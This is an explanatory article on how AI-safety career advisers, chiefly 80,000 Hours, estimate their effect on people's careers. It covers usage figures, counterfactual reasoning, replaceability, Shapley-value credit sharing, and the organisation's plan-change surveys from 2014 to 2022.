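# Measuring the influence of career advice on AI safety career choices

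## What career advisers in AI safety do

AI safety is technical, policy and supporting work meant to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. People in the field worry about harms such as AI systems that escape human control, small groups that use AI to seize power, and diseases that AI makes easier to engineer. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* lists career paths that include technical research, governance and policy, security, hardware, and "fieldbuilding", which means recruiting and training other people for the field. Employers include government institutes, think tanks, small charities, and AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

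80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. Some jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction of them have what the employer is looking for. Career advisers try to ease this shortage by bringing in capable people who would otherwise have done something else, getting them into the field sooner, or helping them find a job that suits them better. People have tried to measure how often advisers succeed, using methods that range from simple questionnaires to randomised trials.

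The best-known adviser is 80,000 Hours, a UK charity that is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways to do good. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016. In March 2025 it narrowed its focus to helping people work on making the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI means AI that is about as capable as people at most kinds of thinking.

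In March 2026, the *Advisors* directory on AISafety.com had 19 active and three inactive entries for people and organisations that offer free guidance calls. Some serve specific groups, such as UK civil servants or management consultants. Successif advises experienced professionals who want to move into AI risk work, and had held over 400 sessions with more than 200 of them when it published *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising*. Probably Good covers a wider range of causes. When a reader asked whether to go to it or to 80,000 Hours, Probably Good suggested applying to both, so two advisers can easily influence the same person's career.

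### The services

Most people meet an advisory organisation through something it has published. 80,000 Hours runs a website of articles on problems and career paths, a long-running interview podcast, a newsletter, a career guide in book form and, since 2025, a video programme. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it counted 6.6 million visits to the website in 2024 and about 375,000 hours of podcast listening. Serving one more reader costs almost nothing, but it also leaves very little trace, because people read and listen without identifying themselves.

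One-to-one advising is far more expensive per person and far easier to follow up. 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career* describes a service funded entirely by donors. Applicants spend about ten minutes on a form, which software first assesses using criteria the organisation developed from more than 20,000 applications reviewed by its staff and more than 6,000 calls. The software's decision may stand without human review if the organisation is highly confident that it agrees with its staff. Successful applicants choose an adviser, provide extra information and have a video call. The adviser discusses their options, suggests next steps and can introduce them to experts or hiring managers, and sometimes stays in touch afterwards.

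80,000 Hours looks for applicants who already know some of its ideas, want to work on the problems it focuses on (AI above all) and could excel in a demanding career. This is sensible for a service that can't talk to everyone, but it makes the effect of the advice harder to measure, because the people who get a call were probably already more likely than others to end up in AI safety. Anyone can now use the organisation's experimental AI advisor without applying. It is a chatbot that also accepts an uploaded CV and suggests jobs.

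A job board is a curated list of vacancies at other organisations. The 80,000 Hours board listed 5,498 vacancies in 2024. It includes fellowships, courses and internships because newcomers often don't start with a permanent job. In late 2025, 80,000 Hours added a test version of a personal portal where users get recommendations and can track their applications.

In headhunting, a hiring manager describes the person they need, an AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 candidates, and a human headhunter refines the list (De Santis, *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, August 2026). The employer handles the rest of the hiring process. In its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours noted that its headhunters did not pitch jobs to candidates or help to assess them. A candidate may therefore get an interview because of the service without knowing it.

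### From first article to job

An invented case shows how one person might use several of these services, and at what points each can record something. Hanna is 31 and maintains payment software for a bank in Leeds. In January she watches a video about AI risk, follows a link and reads three articles on the 80,000 Hours website. The web server logs her visit and the minutes she spent reading, but nothing links these records to her name.

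In March, Hanna signs up for the newsletter, which gives the organisation her email address. In May, she applies for a call. Her application form is useful to an evaluator because it gives her own account of her plans before she had spoken to anyone. She intended to stay at the bank, perhaps move into security, and read more about AI in the meantime. After the call in June, the organisation also has the date, the adviser's name, and Hanna's score for how useful she found it. The adviser thinks her security experience is rare in the field, introduces her to two people, and recommends an online course run by another organisation, BlueDot Impact.

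A few weeks later, Hanna writes in a questionnaire that she means to leave banking for AI security. For many people like her, this stated intention is the last thing recorded. She takes the course, and BlueDot now has a file on her as well. She clicks on some forty vacancies on the job board, applies for nine and gets none. The following February, a small AI security group asks the headhunters for candidates, finds Hanna's name on the list and hires her in April. 80,000 Hours will learn of the hire if she or her new employer reports it.

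The purpose of all this is the work Hanna does afterwards. She might spend six years making powerful AI models harder to steal, or find the work dull and return to the bank by Christmas. To record the outcome, someone would have to contact her again years later and judge the worth of what she had done.

By then Hanna can count as a success for the website, the advising team, the job board, the headhunters and BlueDot. Her old flatmate, who had been sending her articles about AI for a year, keeps no record of having influenced her. None of the files shows what she would have done without the advice, which is what an evaluator most wants to know.

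Some people credit career advice for their jobs. In *14+ AI Safety Advisors You Can Speak to*, Bryce wrote that they had ended up in their current role "largely thanks to a call with 80,000 Hours". The main difficulty in measuring the call's influence is turning "largely" into a number.

### The size of 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours cost $10.38 million to run in 2024 and had the equivalent of about 37 full-time staff and contractors. It received 9,444 applications for advising and held 1,317 calls, or about one call for every seven applications. Some people have more than one call, so the share of applicants who get one may be a little lower. The figures below come from its 2025 review.

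| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $6.66M | $9.09M | $10.38M |
| Full-time equivalent staff and contractors | 24.1 | 34.0 | 36.8 |
| Website visits | 4.59M | 6.00M | 6.61M |
| Newsletter subscribers at year end | 279,037 | 428,532 | 562,535 |
| Clicks on job board vacancies | 431,602 | 781,381 | 961,519 |
| Applications for advising | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |

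80,000 Hours has kept growing since. Its *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 gives a staff of 50. Twelve of them worked in career services, which combines advising, headhunting and the job board. Only four of the twelve were advisers holding calls, with a combined target of roughly 300 calls for the first quarter of 2026. In May 2026, Koehler's *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now* still described staff capacity as one of the biggest bottlenecks. The half-year update was the newest entry in 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews* in September 2026, so there were no later figures for the organisation as a whole. For headhunting alone, De Santis reported 187 searches for 79 employers in a single quarter of 2026, compared with 129 searches in all of 2024.

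### Early indicators and outcomes

Every row below the staff row in the table is an early indicator, something an organisation can count soon after providing a service. The organisation hopes it will track the outcome that matters, which is the additional useful work people do over the following years because of the advice. Early indicators are easy to collect and available every week, whereas a manager would have to wait six years to find out about Hanna, which is too long to put off decisions. 80,000 Hours calls these indicators "lead metrics" and says they are not all it cares about.

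Indicators such as newsletter subscriptions and website visits can be very misleading. For example, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertising and sponsoring YouTube channels. Newsletter subscriptions doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, and the results on average met or exceeded staff expectations. In the second quarter of 2025, staff looked at which users the advertisements had brought in and concluded that the advertising was not attracting the most promising ones as cheaply as they would like. They cut the marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. Subscriber growth then slowed and website visits fell, as 80,000 Hours reported in its half-year update. The second half of 2025 was a setback as measured by these indicators, but if the staff's analysis was right, the organisation was spending its money better.

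The number of calls is ambiguous in the same way. It fell in 2024 while applications kept rising. The review also reports that a higher bar for accepting applicants cut calls by about a fifth. Fewer calls with better-chosen people could change more careers or fewer.

Cost per hour of use is a poor measure of the organisation's efficiency. Its total cost rose from about $15 for each hour people spent with its content in 2022 to about $18 in 2024, but this does not necessarily mean it became less efficient, because the cost includes advising and the job board while the hours leave them out. By September 2025, the hours for that year were already more than double the 2024 total, mainly because of video: a single 34-minute film about an AI scenario had 5.1 million views. This increase does not show that twice as many people changed careers.

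Automation further weakens the link between the number of searches and their outcomes. A headhunting search used to take a member of staff two to five hours, but by mid-2025 software had cut that to as little as five minutes, so search counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable. The team seems to have recognised this, since at the end of 2025 it shifted effort from fully automated searches to human searches with AI help, judging that a few excellent lists for top employers were worth more than many good ones. It also counts "strong new leads", meaning candidates whom a hiring manager contacted and had not known of before. This measure is closer to the outcome, but it does not show whether a candidate was hired.

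In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, 80,000 Hours agreed that it was hard to measure how far its programmes move people into important work they would not have done otherwise. It said it did try to measure this, and that usage data was one of six kinds of evidence it used.

### Who uses the estimates

Career advice organisations use estimates of their influence to decide which programmes to run. 80,000 Hours (2026) evaluates its impact to answer strategic questions, improve its services and track whether it is succeeding in its mission. Answering the strategic questions requires comparing its programmes. It paused headhunting in January 2021 partly because early data suggested that the service was less cost-effective than advising, then restarted it in 2023, when it knew more candidates, saw more jobs to fill and expected powerful AI sooner. An error that inflates the estimates for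 every programme equally does little damage to such comparisons, but they are badly distorted if calls get too much credit relative to articles because people remember conversations better than web pages.

Funders have to compare the advice with everything else they could pay for, including research and rival advisers. The most important funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its money comes mainly from the married couple Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025, compared with $60 million for the next largest funder, and projects about $1 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving also funds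 many of the organisations whose effect is in dispute, including BlueDot. In 2020 and 2023 its staff surveyed people who worked in the field, or seemed likely to, about what had influenced their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* says they did this partly to evaluate their own grants.

The inflated figure misleads funders by making advice look better than research. Shared credit is also a problem, because if 80,000 Hours and BlueDot both count Hanna in their results, a funder that supports both may think it has paid for two careers. A funder also needs to know what the next million dollars would achieve, which can be much less than the average million has achieved so far. In its report on 2022, 80,000 Hours guessed that its impact per staff member was still diminishing as it grew.

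People deciding whether to apply for a call, or whether to act on an adviser's advice, want to know how often the advice helps someone with their background and how often it does harm, for instance by steering a person into work that is less valuable than what they would otherwise have done. A total of careers changed is of little use to them. 80,000 Hours accepts that such harm happens and considers it much rarer than the good outcomes, but adds that people who never get involved are hard to survey. Someone thinking of leaving a banking career because of a call has reason to ask for better evidence than someone deciding whether to apply for one, which involves only a short form and a conversation.

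## What it means for advice to have caused a career

The claim that a call with an adviser moved Hanna from her bank into AI security depends on what would have happened without the call, which nobody can observe. This is called the counterfactual, and the effect of the advice is the difference between it and what actually happened. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* points out that effective altruism took this way of thinking from economics.

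Estimating that difference means answering three questions. Would Hanna have entered the field anyway, and if so, when? Would the security group otherwise have hired someone about as good? How much credit for the change should the adviser get, given that BlueDot's course, the headhunters and her old flatmate also contributed? Hanna can make a decent guess at the first. She can't answer the second, because she never saw the other applications, and the answer to the third depends partly on which rule people choose for dividing credit.

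### Years added

A simple formula deals with the first two questions:

*effect = years added × yearly gain over the next-best hire − value of what the person would otherwise have done in those years*

Suppose Hanna starts in AI security at 32 and leaves at 42. Without the call, she would have started on her own a year later, at 33, and still left at 42. She works in the field for ten years but would have worked nine of them anyway, so the advice added one. This kind of effect is called a speed-up.

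To illustrate the rest of the formula, we can value a year of Hanna's work at an invented 100 points. The runner-up for her job would have produced 70 points a year, and a year at the bank, including any donations she would have made, is worth 5. An organisation that counted her whole career would claim 1,000 points. The formula gives much smaller figures, which depend heavily on the counterfactual.

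| What would have happened without the call | Years added | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna never enters the field, and the runner-up gets the job | 10 | 10 × 30 − 50 | 250 |
| Hanna enters a year later, and the runner-up does the job until then | 1 | 1 × 30 − 5 | 25 |
| The same, but the runner-up is just as good as Hanna | 1 | 1 × 0 − 5 | −5 |
| Hanna enters a year later, and the job stands empty until then | 1 | 1 × 100 − 5 | 95 |

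In the third row, the advice does slight harm, because the security group gets the same work either way and the world loses what Hanna would have done at the bank.

The example assumes that she leaves at 42 with or without the advice. If she would instead have worked ten years in either case, the advice adds no years and only makes her start earlier. That can still be valuable. Many people in AI safety expect very powerful AI soon, so they value a year of work now more than one a decade from now.

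Nobody knows which row of the table is true of a real person, so an evaluator has to work with probabilities. Say there is a 20% chance that Hanna would never have entered the field and an 80% chance that she would have entered a year later. The expected number of years added is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.8. Two of those years come from the 20% chance that she would never have entered, so the estimate depends mostly on that probability, which is very hard to judge for someone who was already reading about AI risk before she applied for a call.

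80,000 Hours described how it estimated its own impact in a June 2018 reply to Joey Savoie's *Triple counting impact in EA* (2018). It most often assumed that someone would eventually have made the same career move without its help, and that its help had brought the move forward by between six months and four years. It rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a plan change, a change in someone's intended career due at least partly to advice.

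### Whether someone else would have done the job

The other half of the formula depends on replaceability, which is how likely it is that someone about as good would have filled the job if this person had not taken it. This probably varies widely between kinds of AI safety work.

People in junior research posts look the easiest to replace. Fellowships that train junior researchers reject most applicants, and their graduates compete for a limited number of jobs. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs one of these fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior people to supervise newcomers. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality drops, so employers pick people who need little supervision, and promising juniors go unhired. Some larger organisations could have absorbed more staff but for internal limits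 on headcount. Interviewees also expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, because experienced engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than beginners do.

In governance, people who combined policy knowledge with experience inside government were scarce, although MATS Research did fewer interviews in that field. These findings summarize impressions and include no figures for vacancies or applicants.

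Senior operations posts, such as head of operations or chief of staff, are hard to fill for another reason. Employers want someone who has run things at a serious organisation and who understands and cares about AI safety, but they complain that they mostly find people who meet only one of these requirements. Few training programmes look for people who meet both, because most select for research skill. The evidence for this shortage is largely anecdotal.

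If this picture is roughly right, an adviser may achieve more by persuading one experienced manager to switch than by adding several strong graduates to a long queue of applicants. A manager who can supervise three juniors makes room for three people who were already waiting, so part of their work counts toward the manager's yearly gain.

However, a large number of applicants is weak evidence that the person hired is replaceable. The best of 300 applicants may be far better than the second best. An employer with no time to train anyone may also prefer to leave the post empty if nobody else meets the standard, which puts the hire in the last row of the table. Employers could resolve much of this uncertainty by saying who came second and what they would have done if their first choice had not applied. None of the 17 AI safety talent programmes that one evaluation specialist audited in 2026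 had published evidence on this.

The effect also depends on what the person who loses the job to Hanna does next. They might go back to ordinary software work, in which case the field has swapped one worker for another. Or they might take a different safety job and displace a third person, who might displace a fourth, and so on. Randomised trials have found this kind of displacement among ordinary job-seekers. If someone in this chain takes a post that would otherwise have stayed unfilled, the field ends up one person larger.

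People who run talent programmes reply that, as well as getting people hired who would not otherwise have been, they help employers fill posts sooner. On the scale used above, filling Hanna's post three months earlier is worth 25 points, even if the employer would eventually have found someone just as good.

They also screen candidates. Employers interviewed by MATS Research trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a reputable colleague, far more than credentials, interviews or publications. Some wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research than a three-month fellowship but let a programme assess four or five times as many people. Whoever does this screening saves time for senior staff, who are in the shortest supply in the field.

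This is a good argument for a fellowship, whose mentors watch people work for months, but a weaker one for an adviser who has spoken to someone once on a video call. Headhunters fall in between, since a short list of suitable names saves an employer some searching. A count of changed careers leaves these benefits out. Measuring them would require records of how long vacancies stayed open and how many hours staff spent on hiring.

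### Two influences on one career

Omar, another invented case, is a physics student who joins his university's AI safety group in his second year and has an advising call in his third. He goes on to do AI safety research. Suppose the group and the call were both necessary. The call would have meant nothing to him without the group, his interest would have faded without the call, and in either case he would now be working in optics.

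The group can truthfully say that Omar would not have had a career in AI safety without its work, and so can the adviser. Each has a "but-for" effect of one career, but if both report it, adding their claims together double counts Omar's career.

Savoie gave the example of a new charity, Fortify Health. Its founders could take full credit for it, but both thought it would not have happened without support from Charity Science, Savoie's organisation, which could then take full credit as well. The early donors also had a claim. Counting full credit more than once can hide a loss. If four organisations each spent $500 on bringing about the same $1,000 donation, each would report that it had doubled its money, although together they had spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

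*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, an essay on the same puzzle, defends the individual claims and argues that the mistake is adding them up. The group's effect on Omar is the difference between the actual world and one without the group, where the adviser does whatever he or she would have done in the group's absence. For the adviser's effect, the comparison is with a world that lacks only the adviser. For their joint effect, it is with a world that lacks both, and the answer is one career. Each comparison uses a different imaginary world, so there is no reason to expect the first two effects to add up to the third.

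The logic is right, but it only helps a reader who knows that the two claims are about the same person. A funder who gets one report from the group and another from the adviser, both with names removed, can't tell whether they describe the same person.

80,000 Hours replied to Savoie that cases like this were fairly uncommon. It argued that without Charity Science, the founders might well have started something similar or done other valuable work. It added that its own discounts made it hard in practice for the total credit claimed to exceed 100%. That depends on everyone else discounting too. If the university group claims all the credit for Omar and the adviser claims 30%, the total is 130%.

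If instead either the group or the call would have been enough to bring Omar into AI safety, removing just one of them would not have changed his career. Each therefore has a but-for effect of zero, and the effects sum to zero careers, even though Omar would be in optics if neither had existed. Organisations that serve the same people can all look useless by this measure while being very useful together.

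### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, avoids both results. It credits each party with its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could have arrived.

The group and the call can come in only two orders. When both are necessary, the first adds nothing by itself and the second adds the whole career. Each therefore contributes 0 in one order and 1 in the other, an average of one half. When either would have sufficed, the first adds the whole career and the second adds nothing, so each party's average is again one half.

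| | But-for effect of the group | But-for effect of the call | Sum | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both were necessary | 1 | 1 | 2 | ½ |
| Either would have sufficed | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |

Sempere (2019) argued in *Shapley values* that altruists should try to maximise their Shapley value instead of their but-for effect. Part of its appeal is that it is the only method of dividing credit that meets four reasonable conditions. The shares add up to the total. Parties that contribute equally in every combination get equal shares. A party that never adds anything gets nothing. And if two independent projects are treated as one, each party's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

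Most influences are less clear-cut than Omar's. Suppose another student has a 40% chance of entering the field with the group alone, 20% with the call alone, 90% with both and no chance with neither. The group adds 40 percentage points if it comes first and 70 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 55 points. The call adds 20 or 50, so its value is 35. The two values add up to 90 points, the combined effect of the group and the call, whereas the but-for effects of 70 and 50 add up to 120.

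The percentages would be hard to estimate. A student might be able to guess what would have happened without the call, but to calculate the Shapley value, an evaluator must also know what would have happened with the call and without the group. Five influences make 32 combinations, and the student has no experience of nearly all of them.

The shares of credit also depend on who is counted. Omar was necessary, so if he is counted, he, the group and the adviser get a third each. If the group and the adviser then merge into one organisation, it and Omar get half each. The group and the adviser's combined share falls from two-thirds to half because their legal structure changed, even though their work did not. Sempere (2020) acknowledged this flaw in *Shapley Values II*, which rewards organisations for splitting up. 80,000 Hours could increase its share of the credit for a career by listing its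 website, advisers and job board as three separate parties.

Effort makes no difference to the result either. In one of Sempere's examples, somebody hears about a project and phones a friend, who puts in all of the $1,000 and 100 hours it needs. Somebody else makes the same call but then contributes half the money and time. Both callers get the same share. By the same reasoning, if Omar needed both one advising call and two years of supervision, the adviser and the supervisor would get equal credit. Sempere noted that but-for reasoning is just as easy to exploit in this way.

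The method also applies to replaceability. Sempere imagined a job worth 100 units, with three equally qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. The but-for effect of any one applicant is zero. The Shapley value gives 75 units of credit to the employer, who created the job, and 8.33 to each applicant. With only one applicant, each side gets 50.

### Which figure a funder should use

Sempere's main argument for the Shapley value concerns coordination. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can fund a joint project that needs both gifts and does 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that does 10. If both maximise their but-for effect, they choose the joint project, because each counts all 15 units as the effect of their own gift. Together they then do 15 units of good, when the separate projects would have done 20. The Shapley value of each gift to the joint project is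 only 7.5, so donors who maximise Shapley value choose the separate projects.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the opposing argument in 1984. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) restates it with two people whose combined actions save two lives. Neither could have saved anyone alone, and each would have acted whatever the other did. According to Parfit, each should count both lives, since both depend on each person's choice. An extreme version appears in the discussion under *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*. Your spending $2 would make a project worth $1 billion succeed, but so many others have contributed that your share of the credit is a billionth, or $1. If you count only that share, you won't spend the $2, and the $1 billion is lost.

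In Omar's case, suppose the university group already has its funding and would have led him into AI safety without the advising call. A grant for the call then adds no career, yet the call has a Shapley value of half a career. A funder who relied on that figure would be paying for a career that was going to happen anyway.

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that this misuses it. Money already committed should be taken as given, and once the group is treated as fixed, the call's Shapley value is zero too. That is fair, but few commitments stay fixed for long. Funders watch one another and fill gaps others leave, so a funder who treats everyone else's plans as fixed will often be wrong about them.

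Another reply to Savoie illustrated the practical problem with small sums. In its example, GiveWell, which researches charities, spends $6, and The Life You Can Save, which promotes giving, spends $6 on outreach that uses the research. Together they raise $10, and neither could have raised anything without the other. If the research will go ahead regardless, a donor can turn $6 into $10 by funding the outreach, but a donor who has to pay for both spends $12 to raise $10 and should fund neither.

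Coefficient Giving is often closer to the second donor's position because it funds many of the organisations that influence the same people, so it should judge those grants together. For a smaller funder deciding on a single grant, the best figure is the marginal effect, which is what the grant would change once others have reacted to it. The Shapley value is more useful for a published total, where the shares of several organisations have to add up to the actual number of careers.

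### Giving What We Can's rule

Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge 10% of their income to effective charities, has adopted a rule of thumb for sharing credit, since some people sign up through partner organisations. In *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, Whitfield (2025) estimated that the average pledger gives about $100,000 between signing and retirement. Whitfield then subtracted gifts that people would have made anyway and those that went to less effective charities, discounted gifts far in the future, and attributed the remaining amount, about $15,000 per pledger, to Giving What We Can.

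Under the rule, whichever organisation's work led to the pledge counts $10,000. Giving What We Can counts the other $5,000, spread over the life of the pledge, for its work to keep people giving. The two-to-one ratio reflects a judgement that signing is the most important step. A survey gave this judgement some support, since about 85% of the pledgers who said Giving What We Can had influenced their giving mentioned the pledge as a factor. The figures were meant to be easy to use, to give everyone sensible incentives, and to stop organisations from claiming the full $15,000 just for recruiting a pledger. Whitfield did not present them as technically correct.

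The rule still allows some double counting. If a donor needed both Giving What We Can and GiveWell to give anything, Giving What We Can counts the whole gift, reasoning that it should have an incentive to work with that donor. Whitfield also lacked evidence on whether the pledges that partners bring in are worth as much as other pledges.

Career advisers could split credit in a similar way, perhaps giving two-thirds to whoever first drew Omar into the field and one-third to whoever helped him find a job. They would have to agree on who first drew him in, which is harder than for a pledge with a signature and a date. They would also have to subtract what would have happened anyway before dividing the credit, as Giving What We Can did when it cut $100,000 to $15,000. If two organisations' help brought Hanna in one year early and they split all ten of her years between them, their shares will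 add up to ten years, but she would have worked nine of those anyway.

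## Counting users who say their plans changed

The simplest way to find out whether advice changes careers is to ask the people who received it and count those who say yes. If Hanna writes in a questionnaire that she intends to leave banking because of her call, she is counted. The method is cheap, and it can include readers and podcast listeners as well as people who had a call. 80,000 Hours relied on it in its early years and published enough detail to show how it arrived at its counts.

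### The 2014 survey

In January 2014, 80,000 Hours opened a survey to all its users. It analysed the 206 responses that arrived in the first month. The main question was "Has engaging with 80,000 Hours caused you to significantly change your career plans?", and 80,000 Hours urged respondents to be "brutally honest". Sixty-six people (32%) said yes and 139 said no.

Staff counted a user who said yes only if the user had made a "significant plan change", which they defined as a shift of 20% or more in how likely the user was to pursue a certain mission, cause or next step. The user also had to attribute the shift to 80,000 Hours, and staff had to find that plausible. In their example, someone gives medical school a 55% chance and law school 45%, then changes these to 75% and 25% after reading an article.

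Most respondents wrote one to three sentences about what they had intended before and what they intended now. Nobody asked them for percentages, so staff judged the size of the shift from these descriptions. They excluded five of the yes answers because the change seemed too small or too vague, and added four other respondents, two of whom had decided to donate much more, for a total of 65. One member of staff did the analysis, with comments from colleagues, and 80,000 Hours warned that these judgements could be biased.

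Later that year, 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* put the total at 107 by December 2013. Of these, 58 came from the survey, 20 from an evaluation of coaching, 19 from an earlier blog post and 10 from the staff's own knowledge. Staff counted a case only if they could say roughly what the person had planned before and after, and could name something that had changed the person's mind, such as an article or an event. They also picked 20 people at random, wrote a short account of each person's change and asked that person to correct it.

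80,000 Hours dated 14 of the changes to 2011, 34 to 2012 and 59 to 2013. The apparent growth is uncertain because staff could make an informed guess at the date in only 60% of cases. In another 25%, they knew roughly when the person had discovered 80,000 Hours and assumed the change came six months later. They spread the remaining 15% across the years in proportion to the rest.

### Two of the people counted

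80,000 Hours published 27 case studies with these figures. One concerns Edward Green, who had studied computer science and was choosing between working as a programmer, freelancing and founding a start-up. During an internship at 80,000 Hours, Green became convinced that reducing the risks from AI was the most important cause. Afterwards Green was working as a programmer at a consultancy and still considering the same three careers, but planned to donate 2.5% to 5% of income, some of it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group.

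Adam Gleave was studying computer science at Cambridge and expected to go into finance or software. He came to prefer finance because it would let him donate more, accepted an internship in quantitative trading, and planned to donate £50,000 over the next three years. He attributed 70% of his future donations to 80,000 Hours, although he had also heard the arguments for donating from Giving What We Can.

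The total of 107 counts Gleave's case and Green's as one each, although staff chose Gleave's as one of the 13 most valuable and Green's came from the random sample.

Neither of them had moved into AI safety work, which was normal at the time. Of the 20 people in the random sample, 12 had become more likely to consider or pursue "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Only three had become more likely to work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The early totals are evidence that 80,000 Hours could influence careers, but we can learn very little from them about how many people it sent into AI safety.

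### The 2015 definition

In 2015, 80,000 Hours replaced the 20% rule. Under its *New definition of a significant plan change*, a change counted if someone told the organisation that it had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. A change did not count if they only expected to enjoy the new job more. They also had to name the old and new paths and say whether an article, coaching or a conversation had prompted the change.

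The old rule was hard to apply because nobody could measure a 20% shift and because the rule did not match what people ordinarily mean by changing their plans. Someone who went from 80% to 100% confidence in the same career technically qualified, though staff never counted such cases. 80,000 Hours also thought the old wording confused the cause of a change with what the person attributed it to.

The new rules included examples. Moving from maths to economics within academia counted, and so did staying in the same career but giving away an extra 10% of income. Feeling surer of an existing plan did not count, and neither did deciding that a different cause was more pressing while keeping the same job and donations. Green would probably not have counted, since 5% of income is below the threshold. 80,000 Hours did not revise its old figures, because it expected the new definition to change them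 by no more than about 10%. A glossary for its 2018 review still defined the term in much the same way.

The new definition relies almost entirely on what users say. It dropped the requirement that staff have a plausible explanation of how the advice caused the change, so someone who would have made the same move anyway but doesn't realise it counts in full.

80,000 Hours accepted this because it wanted to count plan changes separately from judging their value. It treated its total impact as the number of changes multiplied by their average value. Staff could update the count every month. They left harder questions, such as whether the new plans were better and whether other groups would have brought them about anyway, to an evaluation every year or two. This is useful because two people who read the same survey answers should arrive at nearly the same count, even though their estimates of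 value could differ tenfold.

The number of plan changes can rise while their average value falls. If a popular new web page brings in hundreds of minor changes, managers who track only the count will overestimate how well the year went. In October 2015, 80,000 Hours began rating each change by its expected value as well.

### From 107 to 1,854

80,000 Hours ran its second annual survey from November 2014 to early March 2015. According to 80,000 Hours' *We’ve caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015), 85 of the 218 respondents said their plans had changed. Staff removed 13 people they had already counted and 18 who had described no specific change, which left 54. They found another 27 through other surveys, coaching forms and personal knowledge, bringing the total to 188 by April 2015.

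By the end of that year the total was 453. 80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* divides it into 26 for 2013, 74 for 2014 and 353 for 2015. The 26 is far below the earlier 107, probably mostly because the new series dates each change by when staff recorded it, and they recorded the results of the January 2014 survey in 2014. But the figures for 2013 and 2014 still add up to only 100, because staff had moved some people to a later year when those people made a more valuable change, and had removed others after learning more about them.

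Eleven months later the total had reached 1,854. The number of website visitors grew by 62% in 2016, but the count of plan changes quadrupled. Interactive tools on the website now asked users whether 80,000 Hours had changed their plans, and everyone who attended a workshop or had coaching received a feedback form with the same question. 80,000 Hours' *End of year update on plan changes* reports that, weighted by value, 30% of the year's changes came from the tools, 29% from the workshops and coaching, and 10% from the annual survey.

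Some of this growth was real, since 80,000 Hours put much of its effort that year into the workshops. But an organisation that asks more people more often will also find changes it would previously have missed, so raw totals are a poor way to compare years and a worse way to compare organisations.

In late 2016, 415 people with plan changes said which problems they meant to work on, and they could choose several. Of these, 26% chose risks from AI, fewer than chose health in poor countries or climate change.

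### The 2022 survey

80,000 Hours later moved to fixed criteria that put more weight on what people had done, and recorded 188 "criteria-based plan changes" in 2020 (Todd, 2021, *80,000 Hours Annual Review*). The 2015 total was also 188, by coincidence. 80,000 Hours used similar criteria in its 2022 user survey, which had 2,138 respondents. To meet them, someone had to have taken a different job or graduate course, and to estimate at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours.

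| Result of the 2022 user survey | People |
|---|---|
| Responded | 2,138 |
| Said 80,000 Hours had increased the impact of their career | 1,021 |
| Of these, met the criteria for a plan change | 266 |
| Of the 266, staff found moderately impressive | 69 |
| Of the 266, staff found most impressive | 19 |
| Said 80,000 Hours had reduced the impact of their career | 26 |

About half of the respondents thought that 80,000 Hours had helped, but only about one in eight had made a move that met the criteria. We can't count all 266 of these moves as careers changed by 80,000 Hours. If each person had put the chance that it caused their move at exactly 30%, we would expect it to have caused only about 80 of them. The moves were also spread across many problem areas, so only some were in AI safety.

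80,000 Hours also asked which resource connected with effective altruism had most influenced respondents' careers. 61% named 80,000 Hours, and 7% named the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs effective altruism conferences and other programmes. 80,000 Hours was likely to come first in a survey of its own users, so the 61% is weak evidence of its importance in the wider field. Surveys drawn from outside its user base are better for that. A more informative result is that 59% said the Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced their career plans. Omar, with his student group and his advising call, is a typical case.

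The form also had technical faults. A coding error hid 14 key questions from a significant part of the audience, and 80,000 Hours had to write to those people again. On another question, the form recorded everyone who gave no answer as having discovered 80,000 Hours in 2011.

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported usage figures, jobs people had found through its services, and results from a 2024 survey of the EA community, but gave no results from a later user survey. The 2022 figures predate both its narrower focus on AI and most of the growth in its video audience.

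### Who answers

80,000 Hours promoted the 2022 survey in its newsletter, on its podcast, on social media and through advertisements. It also emailed everyone in its records who had received advising, some rejected applicants, and people whose plan changes it had already recorded. Another mailing went to people named in an internal chat channel called "wins", where staff share news of users they have helped into jobs. Team leaders wrote personally to people their programmes had influenced.

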